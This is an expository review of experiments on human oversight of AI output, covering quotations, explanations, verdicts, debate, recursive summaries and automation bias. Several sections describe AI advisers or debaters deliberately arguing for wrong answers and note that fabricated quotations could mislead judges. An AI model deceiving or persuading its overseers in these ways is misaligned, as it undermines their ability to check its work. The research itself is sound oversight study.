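People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who read nothing. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and often said that the quotations made the explanation convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation denied that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated both facts.

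Adding the passages to the explanation eliminated the time saving and did not reliably undo the harm. Each group had only 16 people, so the difference between 35% and 43% could easily be due to chance.

Passages have their own weakness, since the search may miss something and a reviewer can't tell from the passages what it missed. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten passages lacked at least one sentence needed to judge the claim. The explanations were right less often on those claims (68% compared with 80%), and so were the people, whichever kind of help they had.

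A larger experiment later confirmed that explanations persuade people whether or not the explanations are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from a fictitious assistant that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answers came with an explanation and links to sources.

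| Shown to participants | Accuracy when the answer was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and source links | 73% | 32% |
| All three | 80% | 23% |

The second column is low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. Source links helped in both columns, though people opened one only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the assistant's answer was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who click links and those who don't.

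### The DeepMind study

Neither experiment shows which part of an explanation causes the harm, because the reasoning and the verdict were shown together or everyone saw the verdict. The talk *Scalable Oversight* described a plan to separate these parts but had no results. The finished study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

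The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks that people had written. It split a sentence into its factual claims, searched the web for each one, and selected verbatim quotations. Then it explained whether the quotations supported each claim and gave the sentence a verdict. The verdict was "accurate" only if every claim was accurate. A separate program rejected outputs that cited no evidence for a claim or misquoted a page.

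The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence to get a confidence figure. On average, about 33 runs passed the program's checks. The most common verdict among those runs became the final one, and the share of runs with that verdict became the confidence. If 20 of 33 runs return "accurate", the final verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence. The confidence figures matched the assistant's actual accuracy fairly well.

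Jain and colleagues then divided crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no assistant. Eight saw different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence, and the last saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Everyone could search the web, and the assisted groups were warned that the help might mislead them. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of these, a lower rate than that of the unaided reviewers.

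| Shown to reviewers | All 280 sentences | Where the verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) |
| Two opposed cases | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

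Quotations were the only form of help that beat the unaided group by a statistically significant margin. They raised accuracy on sentences where the assistant's verdict was right and did no harm where it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further where the verdict was right, but lowered it so much where the verdict was wrong that little of the gain was left. Reviewers over-relied on the verdict in this way even when they also saw a low confidence figure. They also over-relied on a verdict shown with only a confidence figure, while a verdict on its own did no statistically significant harm.

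The advantage of quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers compared nine forms of help with the same baseline, and the p-value for quotations was 0.023. Even if none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be roughly one in five. Quotations were clearly better than only two of the other eight displays, the opposed cases and the verdict with confidence. A chart caption in the paper also gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, which would shrink the gain, although the breakdown by verdict fits 67.3%.

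Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled reviewers' pay if they got at least 80% right. Reviewers given quotations scored 72.4% and unaided ones 68.9%, a difference in the same direction as before but not statistically significant. The bonus did not stop reviewers from following wrong verdicts.

Reviewers took longer with any of the displays than they did unaided, and longest with the bare search results, perhaps because there was so much to read.

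### Letting the assistant settle the easy sentences

The 280 sentences came from a rule for dividing the work, in which the assistant's verdict stands if its confidence is above 62% and people judge the rest. On the full set, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual unaided reviewers and 80.6% for a majority vote of several. People could still improve the overall result because they were more accurate than the assistant on the sentences where it was unsure.

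The assistant gets about 1,513 of its 1,638 confident sentences right. What the combined system adds to that depends on who judges the other 280:

| Who judges the 280 doubtful sentences | Correct, out of 280 (calculated) | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 169 | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, by majority vote | 200 | 89.3% |
| People with quotations, by majority vote | 237 | 91.3% |
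| People who never make a mistake (hypothetical) | 280 | 93.5% |

Combining the assistant's confident verdicts with the judgements of assisted people achieved more than half of the improvement that better human judgement could have added. Most of the remaining errors are ones the assistant made confidently, which nobody reviewed under this rule.

The 91.3% is probably a little higher than it would be on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the result. They also needed more ratings per sentence than their ten groups had supplied, so they ran the quotation condition again with 264 people, some of whom had taken part before.

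### Practised reviewers gained nothing from the quotations

A later wave of the study suggests that this experience mattered. It used the same pool of crowdworkers, who by then had done a lot of fact-checking. Unaided individuals now got 82.7% of the full set right, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Practice apparently improved their accuracy as much as the quotations had improved the newcomers'. Some of the improvement may have another cause, such as better reviewers being more likely to return.

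Quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Reviewers who saw the assistant's full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, scored 70.0%, worse than unaided reviewers. The combined system reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who had quotations. About half of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% could therefore have come from practice, though the comparison is rough because the later wave collected fewer ratings per sentence.

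The results of a trial with new reviewers can go out of date within weeks. Quotations that helped reviewers in the first week may no longer help them by the tenth, and a verdict from the assistant may start to make their judgments worse.

### What "wrong" means when nobody sees the verdict

Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right. But reviewers in the quotation group never saw that verdict, and the quotations behind a wrong verdict may be good. For example, the assistant might quote the trial paper's line that 240 patients enrolled, mistake that for the number screened, and call the report's "240" inaccurate. A reviewer who sees only the quotation will probably judge the report's sentence correctly.

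The 64.0% therefore shows that hiding a wrong conclusion is safer, but not that people can resist misleading quotations. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and fixing it would require labelling the quotations themselves as helpful or misleading.

The study also tested this choice on doubtful sentences, where a verdict was least useful. The assistant was right on only three in five of them, so hiding its opinion did little harm. On sentences where the assistant was more confident, some displays that showed more of its opinion did better than quotations, but the assistant alone did better still. Whether showing a verdict helps on average depends on how often the verdict is right.

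Long reports add difficulties that this study left out. Jain and colleagues used single sentences because reliable labels were easier to get for them, so reviewers didn't have to notice a conflict between pages or combine many small judgements into a score. The reviewers were crowdworkers chosen for general competence. Specialists might use the quotations better, or might not need them.

### Whether people read the evidence

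Quotations help only if reviewers read them, and layout seems to have a large effect on whether they do. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put two evidence documents on the same page as each claim, one click away. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any. Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, followed a link to an outside website in only a quarter of cases. Explanations still reduced reading in the 2026 study, where 55–57% of participants who had one opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who did not.

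In this experiment, explanations did not make wrong verdicts more persuasive. Participants accepted a wrong verdict 36% of the time without an explanation, and 32% or 39% of the time with one, depending on its type. Every group had both the evidence and the verdict, so the experiment can't show whether having the evidence explains this result. Participants could also choose to do "more research" instead of using the verdict, which let them reject it without knowing the right answer.

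The pilot sessions may be more informative. Warren and colleagues first asked people to decide, without a time limit, whether each claim was true. People often read the documents and paid little attention to the assistant's verdict or explanation. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the assistant, so they changed the task and added a five-minute limit. The pilot version seems better for getting independent judgements.

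Some participants read the evidence but did not weigh it well. The documents did not name their sources, and these participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability, even though almost every passage in a drug report contains them.

### A verdict can lower the bar

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people demand before they call something a fault, without a visible change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present in each set. Some people got a recommendation from a simulated assistant that was right 70% of the time, while others could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who got recommendations said a theme was present on weaker evidence.

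The researchers measured this with the criterion from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A lower c means the person needs less evidence to accept a theme. A recommendation with an explanation lowered c by 0.34 compared with no help.

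Suppose a reviewer marks 60% of real faults and 10% of sound passages, which gives a c of 0.51. If c falls by 0.34 and the reviewer is no better at telling faults from sound passages, they will mark 72% of the faults and 17% of the sound passages. In a report with 10 faults and 200 sound passages, the reviewer would mark about one more fault and 15 more sound passages.

People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a c only 0.09 lower than the unaided group. A bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19, which isn't much more given the uncertainty, so the clearest contrast is with recommendations that came with explanations. People were again slower with evidence, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation. Word puzzles are very different from research reports, so the exact size of the shift probably won't carry over.

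### Two opposed cases

An assistant can present both sides to give reviewers the reasoning without pushing them towards an answer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people shown both sides were more accurate than people shown a single explanation when that explanation was wrong (56% against 35%), but less accurate when it was right (73% against 87%), which was far more common.

A model can write a convincing case for a false claim. In one example, the false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The supporting case repeated this as if it came from Wikipedia, and the opposing case correctly gave his rank as fifth. A reader without the source can judge the two cases only by their tone. About 42% of the reasons participants gave amounted to choosing the side that seemed stronger.

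Of all the displays in the DeepMind study, reviewers were least accurate with opposed cases, although the gap between them and unaided reviewers could be due to chance. Opposed cases neither helped reviewers when the assistant's verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong, so many reviewers may have ignored them. The display was twice as long as any other, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides.

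In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued over a claim about COVID-19 for three rounds, citing sources, and a human judge could question them. Judges ended up right 70.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for judges who talked to a single adviser.

However, that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time and left people slightly less accurate than before they used it. It is fairer to compare judges with their own first answers, and by that measure debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. The judges gave those first answers before seeing any evidence, whereas the unaided reviewers in the DeepMind study could search the web, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Each session also took about 11 minutes, so a report with 300 claims would take about 55 hours.

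Showing people several candidate answers with reasons has not solved the problem either. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that this helped people mainly where the model was right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people who saw such candidates corrected fewer of the model's errors.

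### Showing a contradiction

When the assistant shows conflicting sentences side by side, such as those with the two patient counts, readers can see most of the problem without further explanation. The designer still has to decide whether the assistant should also label them a "contradiction".

When the assistant calls two passages a "contradiction", it is giving a verdict, and that verdict will often be wrong. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) ran an assistant called CLAIRE on 700 random facts from Wikipedia. It flagged 44 as possibly conflicting with another article, and a manual check confirmed 23. A reviewer who reads "contradiction" may stop looking for an innocent explanation of two different patient counts, such as 240 patients in the main trial and 420 in both trials together.

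Leaving the word out carries the opposite risk, that people overlook a real conflict. Kim and colleagues found that three of their assistant's wrong answers contradicted themselves within a paragraph. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People still agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for consistent wrong answers. Two sentences side by side are easier to compare than two figures in a paragraph, but people may still need a pointer to a subtle conflict.

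Passages shown without explanation can also confuse people who don't know the subject. Semnani and colleagues saw this with plain search results, so their system, CLAIRE, adds notes that distinguish people or things with similar names and explain technical terms. When people used it to label facts for a dataset, it also gave them two readings of the evidence, one in which the passages conflict and one in which they don't. In a separate trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with a browser version than with their usual tools. The trial was very small and didn't test the passages alone, so it can't show how much the notes contributed.

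A reasonable default is to show the two passages under a heading that names what they have in common, such as "number of patients", and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. The heading shouldn't be "patients in the main trial", because the reviewer has to decide whether both numbers describe the main trial. Each passage should include enough surrounding text to capture a qualifier like "across both trials". The assistant can hide its reasoning and verdict until the reviewer has answered. If the reviewer agrees that the numbers conflict, the assistant should then show the enrolment line from the published trial.

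When a report leaves something out, the assistant has no second passage to show. The closest it can come is to show the source's line about dropouts next to the part of the report where a reader would expect dropouts to be mentioned, but the reviewer still has to search the rest of the report.

If the assistant shows only pairs of passages that it suspects, showing a pair reveals its opinion even without a label. Reviewers in the DeepMind study saw quotations for both sound and faulty sentences, so the presence of a quotation didn't reveal which kind a sentence was. A designer could come closer to this by including a few pairs that agree, such as two pages that both give 240, though reviewing them would take some time. None of these experiments compared the same passages with and without the word "contradiction", but this would be easy to test on a few reports with known conflicts and a few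 harmless pairs.

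## Summaries and extracts: judging a text one has not read in full

Flags and quotations make a long text easier to judge, but the reviewer still has to read it, which takes more than a working day for a book. An assistant can save most of that time by giving the reviewer a summary or a few selected quotations to read instead. The reviewer then sees only what the assistant passed on. This can work for questions that a few passages can answer, but it works badly for finding contradictions and missing content.

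### Recursive summarisation, step by step

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) wanted to train a GPT-3 model to summarise whole novels. Reviewers needed over 12 hours on average to read one book, so the researchers split the task into pieces that a person could judge in minutes.

A program cuts the book into about 200 sections of around 600 tokens each, and the model summarises each section in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarises the joined text. The process repeats with the new summaries, up to eight at a time, until one summary covers the whole book, usually after four rounds. At each step the model also receives as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as will fit, for context.

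People wrote example summaries or chose the better of two model summaries, and the researchers trained the model on these summaries and choices. In the first round, a reviewer spent about 2.5 minutes reading a section and 1.5 minutes on each comparison. In later rounds, the reviewer read summaries instead of the book. Throughout, reviewers had to judge a summary only against the text the model had just summarised, not against the part of the book it covered.

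This rule makes reviewing fast but lets errors build up. If a section summary says that a character died when she only fainted, the reviewer in the next round has to treat her death as a fact. To see how much these errors mattered, Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular books in full and rate the final summaries. The ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the individual steps. A few summaries were about as good as those written by people, but most were much worse, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir did not mention his presidency.

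Some errors came from reading a section in isolation. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A reviewer who saw only that passage could easily have approved the error.

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can take in a whole book at once and probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a reviewer who reads only the summary still cannot notice the ones that remain.

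### How a contradiction disappears

Wu and colleagues were judging summaries of books that people had written. The same method can help someone judge a long machine-written text, if the assistant summarises the text and the reviewer looks for faults in the summary. The drug report shows what can go wrong:

| | Report | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Page 2 | The main trial enrolled 240 adults at 12 sites and compared the drug with a placebo. | The main trial compared the drug with a placebo at 12 sites. |
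| Page 11 | The main trial, which enrolled 420 adults, found fewer relapses among those on the drug. | The main trial found fewer relapses among patients on the drug. |
| Both | | A placebo-controlled trial at 12 sites found that the drug reduced relapses. |

Every summary here is accurate, and a reviewer who compared each one with its input would be right to approve it, but the contradiction has been lost. It would also have been lost if only one of the conflicting numbers had been kept, and "a trial of 420 adults at 12 sites" would look reassuringly precise.

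In a book-length text, two conflicting numbers are unlikely to both stay in the summaries long enough to appear together. Li and colleagues found that conflicting quantities were, on average, 24% of the text apart, or about 48 of Wu's 200 sections. At that distance, the two numbers can't appear side by side in the joined summaries before the third round, so both must be kept through two rounds of summarising. If each number has an even chance of being kept in each round, the chance that both remain after two rounds is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. Even that may be too high for a minor detail, since each round usually shortens the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The model might detect the conflict sooner because its input also includes earlier summaries, but it is unlikely to report the conflict unless the instructions ask for that.

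If both numbers do appear in the summaries, the reviewer can't tell whether the writer model or the summariser made the mistake. Wu and colleagues suggest letting reviewers consult the original when summaries conflict. They didn't build this, partly because their model had a short context window, but it should be much easier now.

A summariser can also silently correct an error in the text. When Wu and colleagues changed many of the names in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although the altered text gave him a different name. A model that has memorised the published drug trial could similarly write "240" where the report has "420", and the reviewer would then approve a faulty report.

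To prevent these losses, the summary has to keep the details that another section might contradict, mainly names, dates and numbers, along with what each number measures. A program can store these details in a table and copy it unchanged from round to round, so that no summarising step can drop an entry. For the drug report, one entry would be "Patients in main trial: 240 (page 2), 420 (page 11), unresolved", with a link to each passage. The model shouldn't choose between the two values. A table for a whole book would be very long, so the reviewer could see only the entries with more than one value. None of the studies discussed here tested such a table, and searching the full text for contradictions is still safer than searching a summary.

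### Links from a summary to its source

Links to the source make a summary easier to check. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes an interface that connects phrases in a machine-written summary to the matching passages in the source. In a usability study, readers with these links answered questions about the summary and source faster. They were also more accurate, especially when the summary contained invented details. The study used only one kind of source text, and its questions required people to compare the summary with the source, so everyone had a reason to use the links.

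People rarely follow links without such a reason. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, 2020) reports that, over a month of English Wikipedia logs, readers clicked on a reference in about one in 300 page views. They clicked more often on short or low-quality articles, which suggests that they were looking for information the article lacked rather than checking what it said. Paid reviewers are more careful, but Kim's participants also left most source links unopened. A designer can record how often reviewers open the links, or show each source passage next to the statement it supports so nobody has to click.

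Another summary may be no substitute for the passages themselves. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what a language model saw when it checked other models' writing for errors. In one example, a model wrote that the retrieved passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The checking model found nothing wrong with this until it saw the passages, one of which gave a price range.

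When a model judge checked news summaries without the article, having a correct reference summary did not improve its performance. But with only the most relevant 11% of a source, it found 98% of the errors it found with the full source. People may perform differently from models, and the test covered only errors that can be found by checking the source. The results still suggest that a few well-chosen extracts are better than a second summary.

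### Summaries of what an agent did

An AI agent that browses the web or writes software leaves a record of its actions that can be too long for anyone to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent called Magentic-UI had completed tasks correctly. They imagined returning to a finished task, and the researchers gave them records annotated with explanations.

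The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, so the study tests how people use good annotations, not whether a model can write them. Each style of annotation also had its own three tasks, which makes the styles hard to compare. Partway through, the researchers realised that "insufficient" was a reasonable answer for several examples. An interface for judging from a summary should therefore let the reviewer say that the summary doesn't give enough information to decide.

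*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an agent that compiles evidence of how a scholar's research has been used. Two reviewers separately checked 507 findings about ten scholars, with the source and the agent's reasoning next to each one. The main measure was the share of findings that both reviewers accepted or edited, which is close to the agent's precision. Reviewers could also add findings the agent had missed, but only those they knew of from elsewhere, so these additions can't measure its recall.

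### Debates about a story the judge can't read

A summary gives the reviewer only one account of a text. Experiments on debate test whether people judge better with two opposing accounts. The best-known experiments use hard questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, taken from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY. The judge chooses between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

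The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from adding arguments to quotations, but its judges had 90 seconds with the full story. In Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers argued for each answer in up to 500 characters and attached one to three quotations. The 194 crowdworkers who judged the answers did best with the quotations alone, worse when the arguments were added, and worst with neither.

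A follow-up by the same team, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Arguments again made no significant difference.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story they could not read. They could question the debaters, most of whom were students from New York University's debate team, and see short quotations that the software certified as genuine. In other sessions, judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after talking to one adviser, even though debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the advantage of debate disappeared.

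Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from debate between models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive. The software again marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with one adviser, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

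| Experiment | Access to the story | Comparison condition | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, one turn | 90 seconds | Quotations only | 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations only | 75% | 72% |
| Michael, human debaters | None | One human adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Michael, GPT-4 debaters | None | One GPT-4 adviser | 80% | 78% |
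| Khan, GPT-4 Turbo debaters | None | One GPT-4 Turbo adviser | 78% | 88% |

(The ranges in the first row cover three groups of questions, and the second row uses the payment scheme that did less to discourage guessing.)

The results may differ partly because Parrish's judges could look for the answer themselves, so the arguments had less to add. Parrish and colleagues first suspected that the arguments failed because the writers hadn't responded to each other, but adding counter-arguments didn't help either.

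The debaters' skill also seems to matter. Michael's GPT-4 debaters quoted less than half as much per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. GPT-4 was also unconvincing as a dishonest adviser. Judges were still right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human did, and this made it harder for debate to beat a single adviser.

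The most important difference may be what each study compared debate with. The two later studies compared it with a single adviser who was wrong half the time, which is easy to improve on. Parrish and colleagues compared it with quotations alone, which was their best condition, but neither later study gave human judges the quotations without the arguments. The results therefore show that two opposed accounts can be safer than one when the reader can't see the text, but not that arguments add anything to well-chosen quotations.

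Debate also depends on somebody finding the right passage. When judges in Michael's human debates chose the wrong answer, the honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of cases. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. With a single human adviser, 52% of mistakes involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues likewise attribute most debate errors to weak arguments for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. They also warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

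For the drug report, one model could argue that the patient numbers are consistent and quote page 2, and its opponent could win by quoting page 11. But somebody first has to ask about the patient numbers. None of these experiments tested a question like "Is anything wrong with this report?", which isn't a choice between two answers.

### Later studies, with nothing hidden

Later human studies used general knowledge instead of a hidden story and had less impressive results. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on questions outside their expertise. Participants were told that GPT-4 was usually correct, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. This group did better than the other half on questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but no better overall.

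In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. So a reviewer who feels surer of a text after some checking may still be wrong about it.

A single persuasive account can also mislead a judge. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, only 49% of the judges who started with the right answer and then met an adviser who argued against it still had the right answer at the end.

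The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of them started with a false belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a single adviser. Even after a debate, accuracy was not far above guessing. The debaters had no hidden source to quote from, so they could not show the judges verified quotations.

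Combining several judges' answers in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Groups that had read the debate gained nothing more from discussing it.

This fits the DeepMind result, in which arguments for opposing sides didn't help reviewers who could search the web. Debate seems most useful when the reviewer can't consult the text and the debaters can give verifiable quotes from it.

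### What a summary can settle, and how to check it

General summaries contain the answers to few specific questions. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and looked for the answers in summaries of the full texts. They found 10 clearly correct answers in ordinary summaries, but 29 when the model was given the question at every step of summarizing. The test was small and informal, and the model was old. Still, a reviewer who wants to know whether the drug report describes the trial's design correctly should ask for a summary of the design, with quotations, instead of a summary of the whole report.

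Summaries with linked passages suit questions about what a report concludes, which topics it covers, and whether it supports a particular claim. Readers need the full text to confirm that a report never contradicts itself or never mentions side effects. They also learn little from a summary about whether the original is clear or repetitive, because the assistant has rewritten the prose. Wu and colleagues note that a novel's small hints of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a main theme.

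A reviewer who relies on a summary should check its statements against the original by picking some at random and reading the linked passages in context. If 10% of the statements were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty correct statements are therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 10%, though a single remaining error could still be serious.

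To find what the summary leaves out, the reviewer can read some random pages of the report before seeing the summary, note what matters on each, and then look for it in the summary. The assistant shouldn't choose the pages, because it may skip the same things it skipped when summarising.

Reading random pages is a poor way to find contradictions. Suppose the drug report has 40 pages and the reviewer reads 10 at random. If the summary misrepresents 4 of the 40, the reviewer has about a 70% chance of reading at least one of them. But the chance of reading both page 2 and page 11, which contradict each other, is only 10/40 × 9/39, or about 6%. Searching the full report for every mention of a few important facts, such as the number of patients, works much better. A search for "enrolled" would find both 240 and 420 within a minute, though it would miss a page that said "420 people took part".

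## When reviewers defer to the flags

An assistant can mislead a reviewer by raising a false flag that the reviewer accepts, or by leaving a fault unmarked so that the reviewer misses it when they would have noticed it alone. Researchers who study automation bias call the first a commission error and the second an omission error, as Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) explain in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*.

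Suppose the drug report gives 240 patients for the main trial and 420 for both trials together. If the assistant flags this as a contradiction, a reviewer who lowers the score without checking has followed a false flag. If the assistant flags three wrong dates but not the missing dropout figure, the reviewer may check the dates, feel that the job is done, and not notice that the figure is missing. Better precision reduces the first kind of mistake. Better recall leaves fewer unflagged faults, but makes the reviewer more likely to miss each one that remains.

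### Why a better assistant makes unmarked faults easier to miss

Suppose a report has ten faults and a reviewer working alone finds half of them. With an assistant, the reviewer accepts every correct flag, then either reads the unmarked text as carefully as before or skips it.

| Assistant's recall | Faults found, reading everything | Faults found, checking only the flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 5 |
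| 70% | 8.5 | 7 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 9 |

Reviewers spend about the same time reading the unmarked text in each row, but doing so helps them find 2.5 more faults with the weakest assistant and only 0.5 more with the strongest. A busy reviewer with a good assistant therefore has little reason to keep reading the unmarked text.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people looked for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. One account is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. A reviewer whose assistant has already flagged nine of a text's ten faults is in much the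 same position, because only one fault is left to find.

The total number of missed faults can still fall. In the table, someone who checks only the flags of the 90% assistant finds more faults than someone who reads everything with the 70% assistant. Deferring to the flags is most dangerous when the assistant's misses are all of one kind. Fox and colleagues found that model judges perform close to chance at detecting missing content, so a reviewer who stops checking unmarked text could miss nearly every omission, including the ones they used to catch.

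### When help turns into harm

Let p be the share of cases in which the assistant is right, g the number of percentage points by which it raises reviewers' accuracy in those cases, and h the number of points by which it lowers their accuracy when it is wrong. The net effect is

pg − (1 − p)h.

With g = 10 and h = 30, an assistant that is right in 90% of cases adds 9 − 3 = 6 points, while one that is right in 60% subtracts 6 points. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even value, p = h / (g + h), here 30/40, or 75%.

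The break-even value of p depends heavily on the design. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, a single explanation raised accuracy by 26 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, so it would have helped on average with any p above 35%. On the doubtful sentences in the DeepMind study, the display with reasoning and a verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when it was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong, so p had to be above roughly 52% for it to help.

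The calculation should treat flagged and unmarked passages separately, because the assistant's overall accuracy can be the wrong value to use for p. Suppose a report has 200 passages, 10 of them faulty, and the assistant correctly flags 5 faults and wrongly flags 6 sound passages. It is right about 189 of the 200 passages, or 94.5%, but 184 of those are sound passages that it left alone. The reviewer would mostly have passed these anyway, so g is close to zero for them. Among the 11 passages it flagged, the assistant is right about 5, or 45%. Ideally, the calculation should also treat each type of fault separately, since an assistant may be right about nearly all numbers and few matters of interpretation.

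The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. If approving a wrong dose matters ten times as much as rejecting a correct sentence, g and h should measure the harm avoided and caused instead of percentage points of accuracy.

### Agreement is a poor sign of over-reliance

Careful reviewers would accept nearly every flag if the flags were good, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that reviewers have stopped thinking. Suppose an assistant raises 100 flags, 90 of them correct, and two reviewers each accept 90. One accepts exactly the 90 correct flags and makes no mistakes. The other accepts all 10 wrong flags and rejects 10 correct ones, making 20 mistakes.

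Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which flags are wrong. A reviewer who accepts a wrong flag may have held the same mistaken view before seeing it, so showing over-reliance also requires knowing what that reviewer, or similar reviewers, would have decided without help.

### Doctors who follow wrong suggestions

The best-known medical experiment provides the first kind of information but not the second. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked on the standard BI-RADS scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

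Share of mammograms rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

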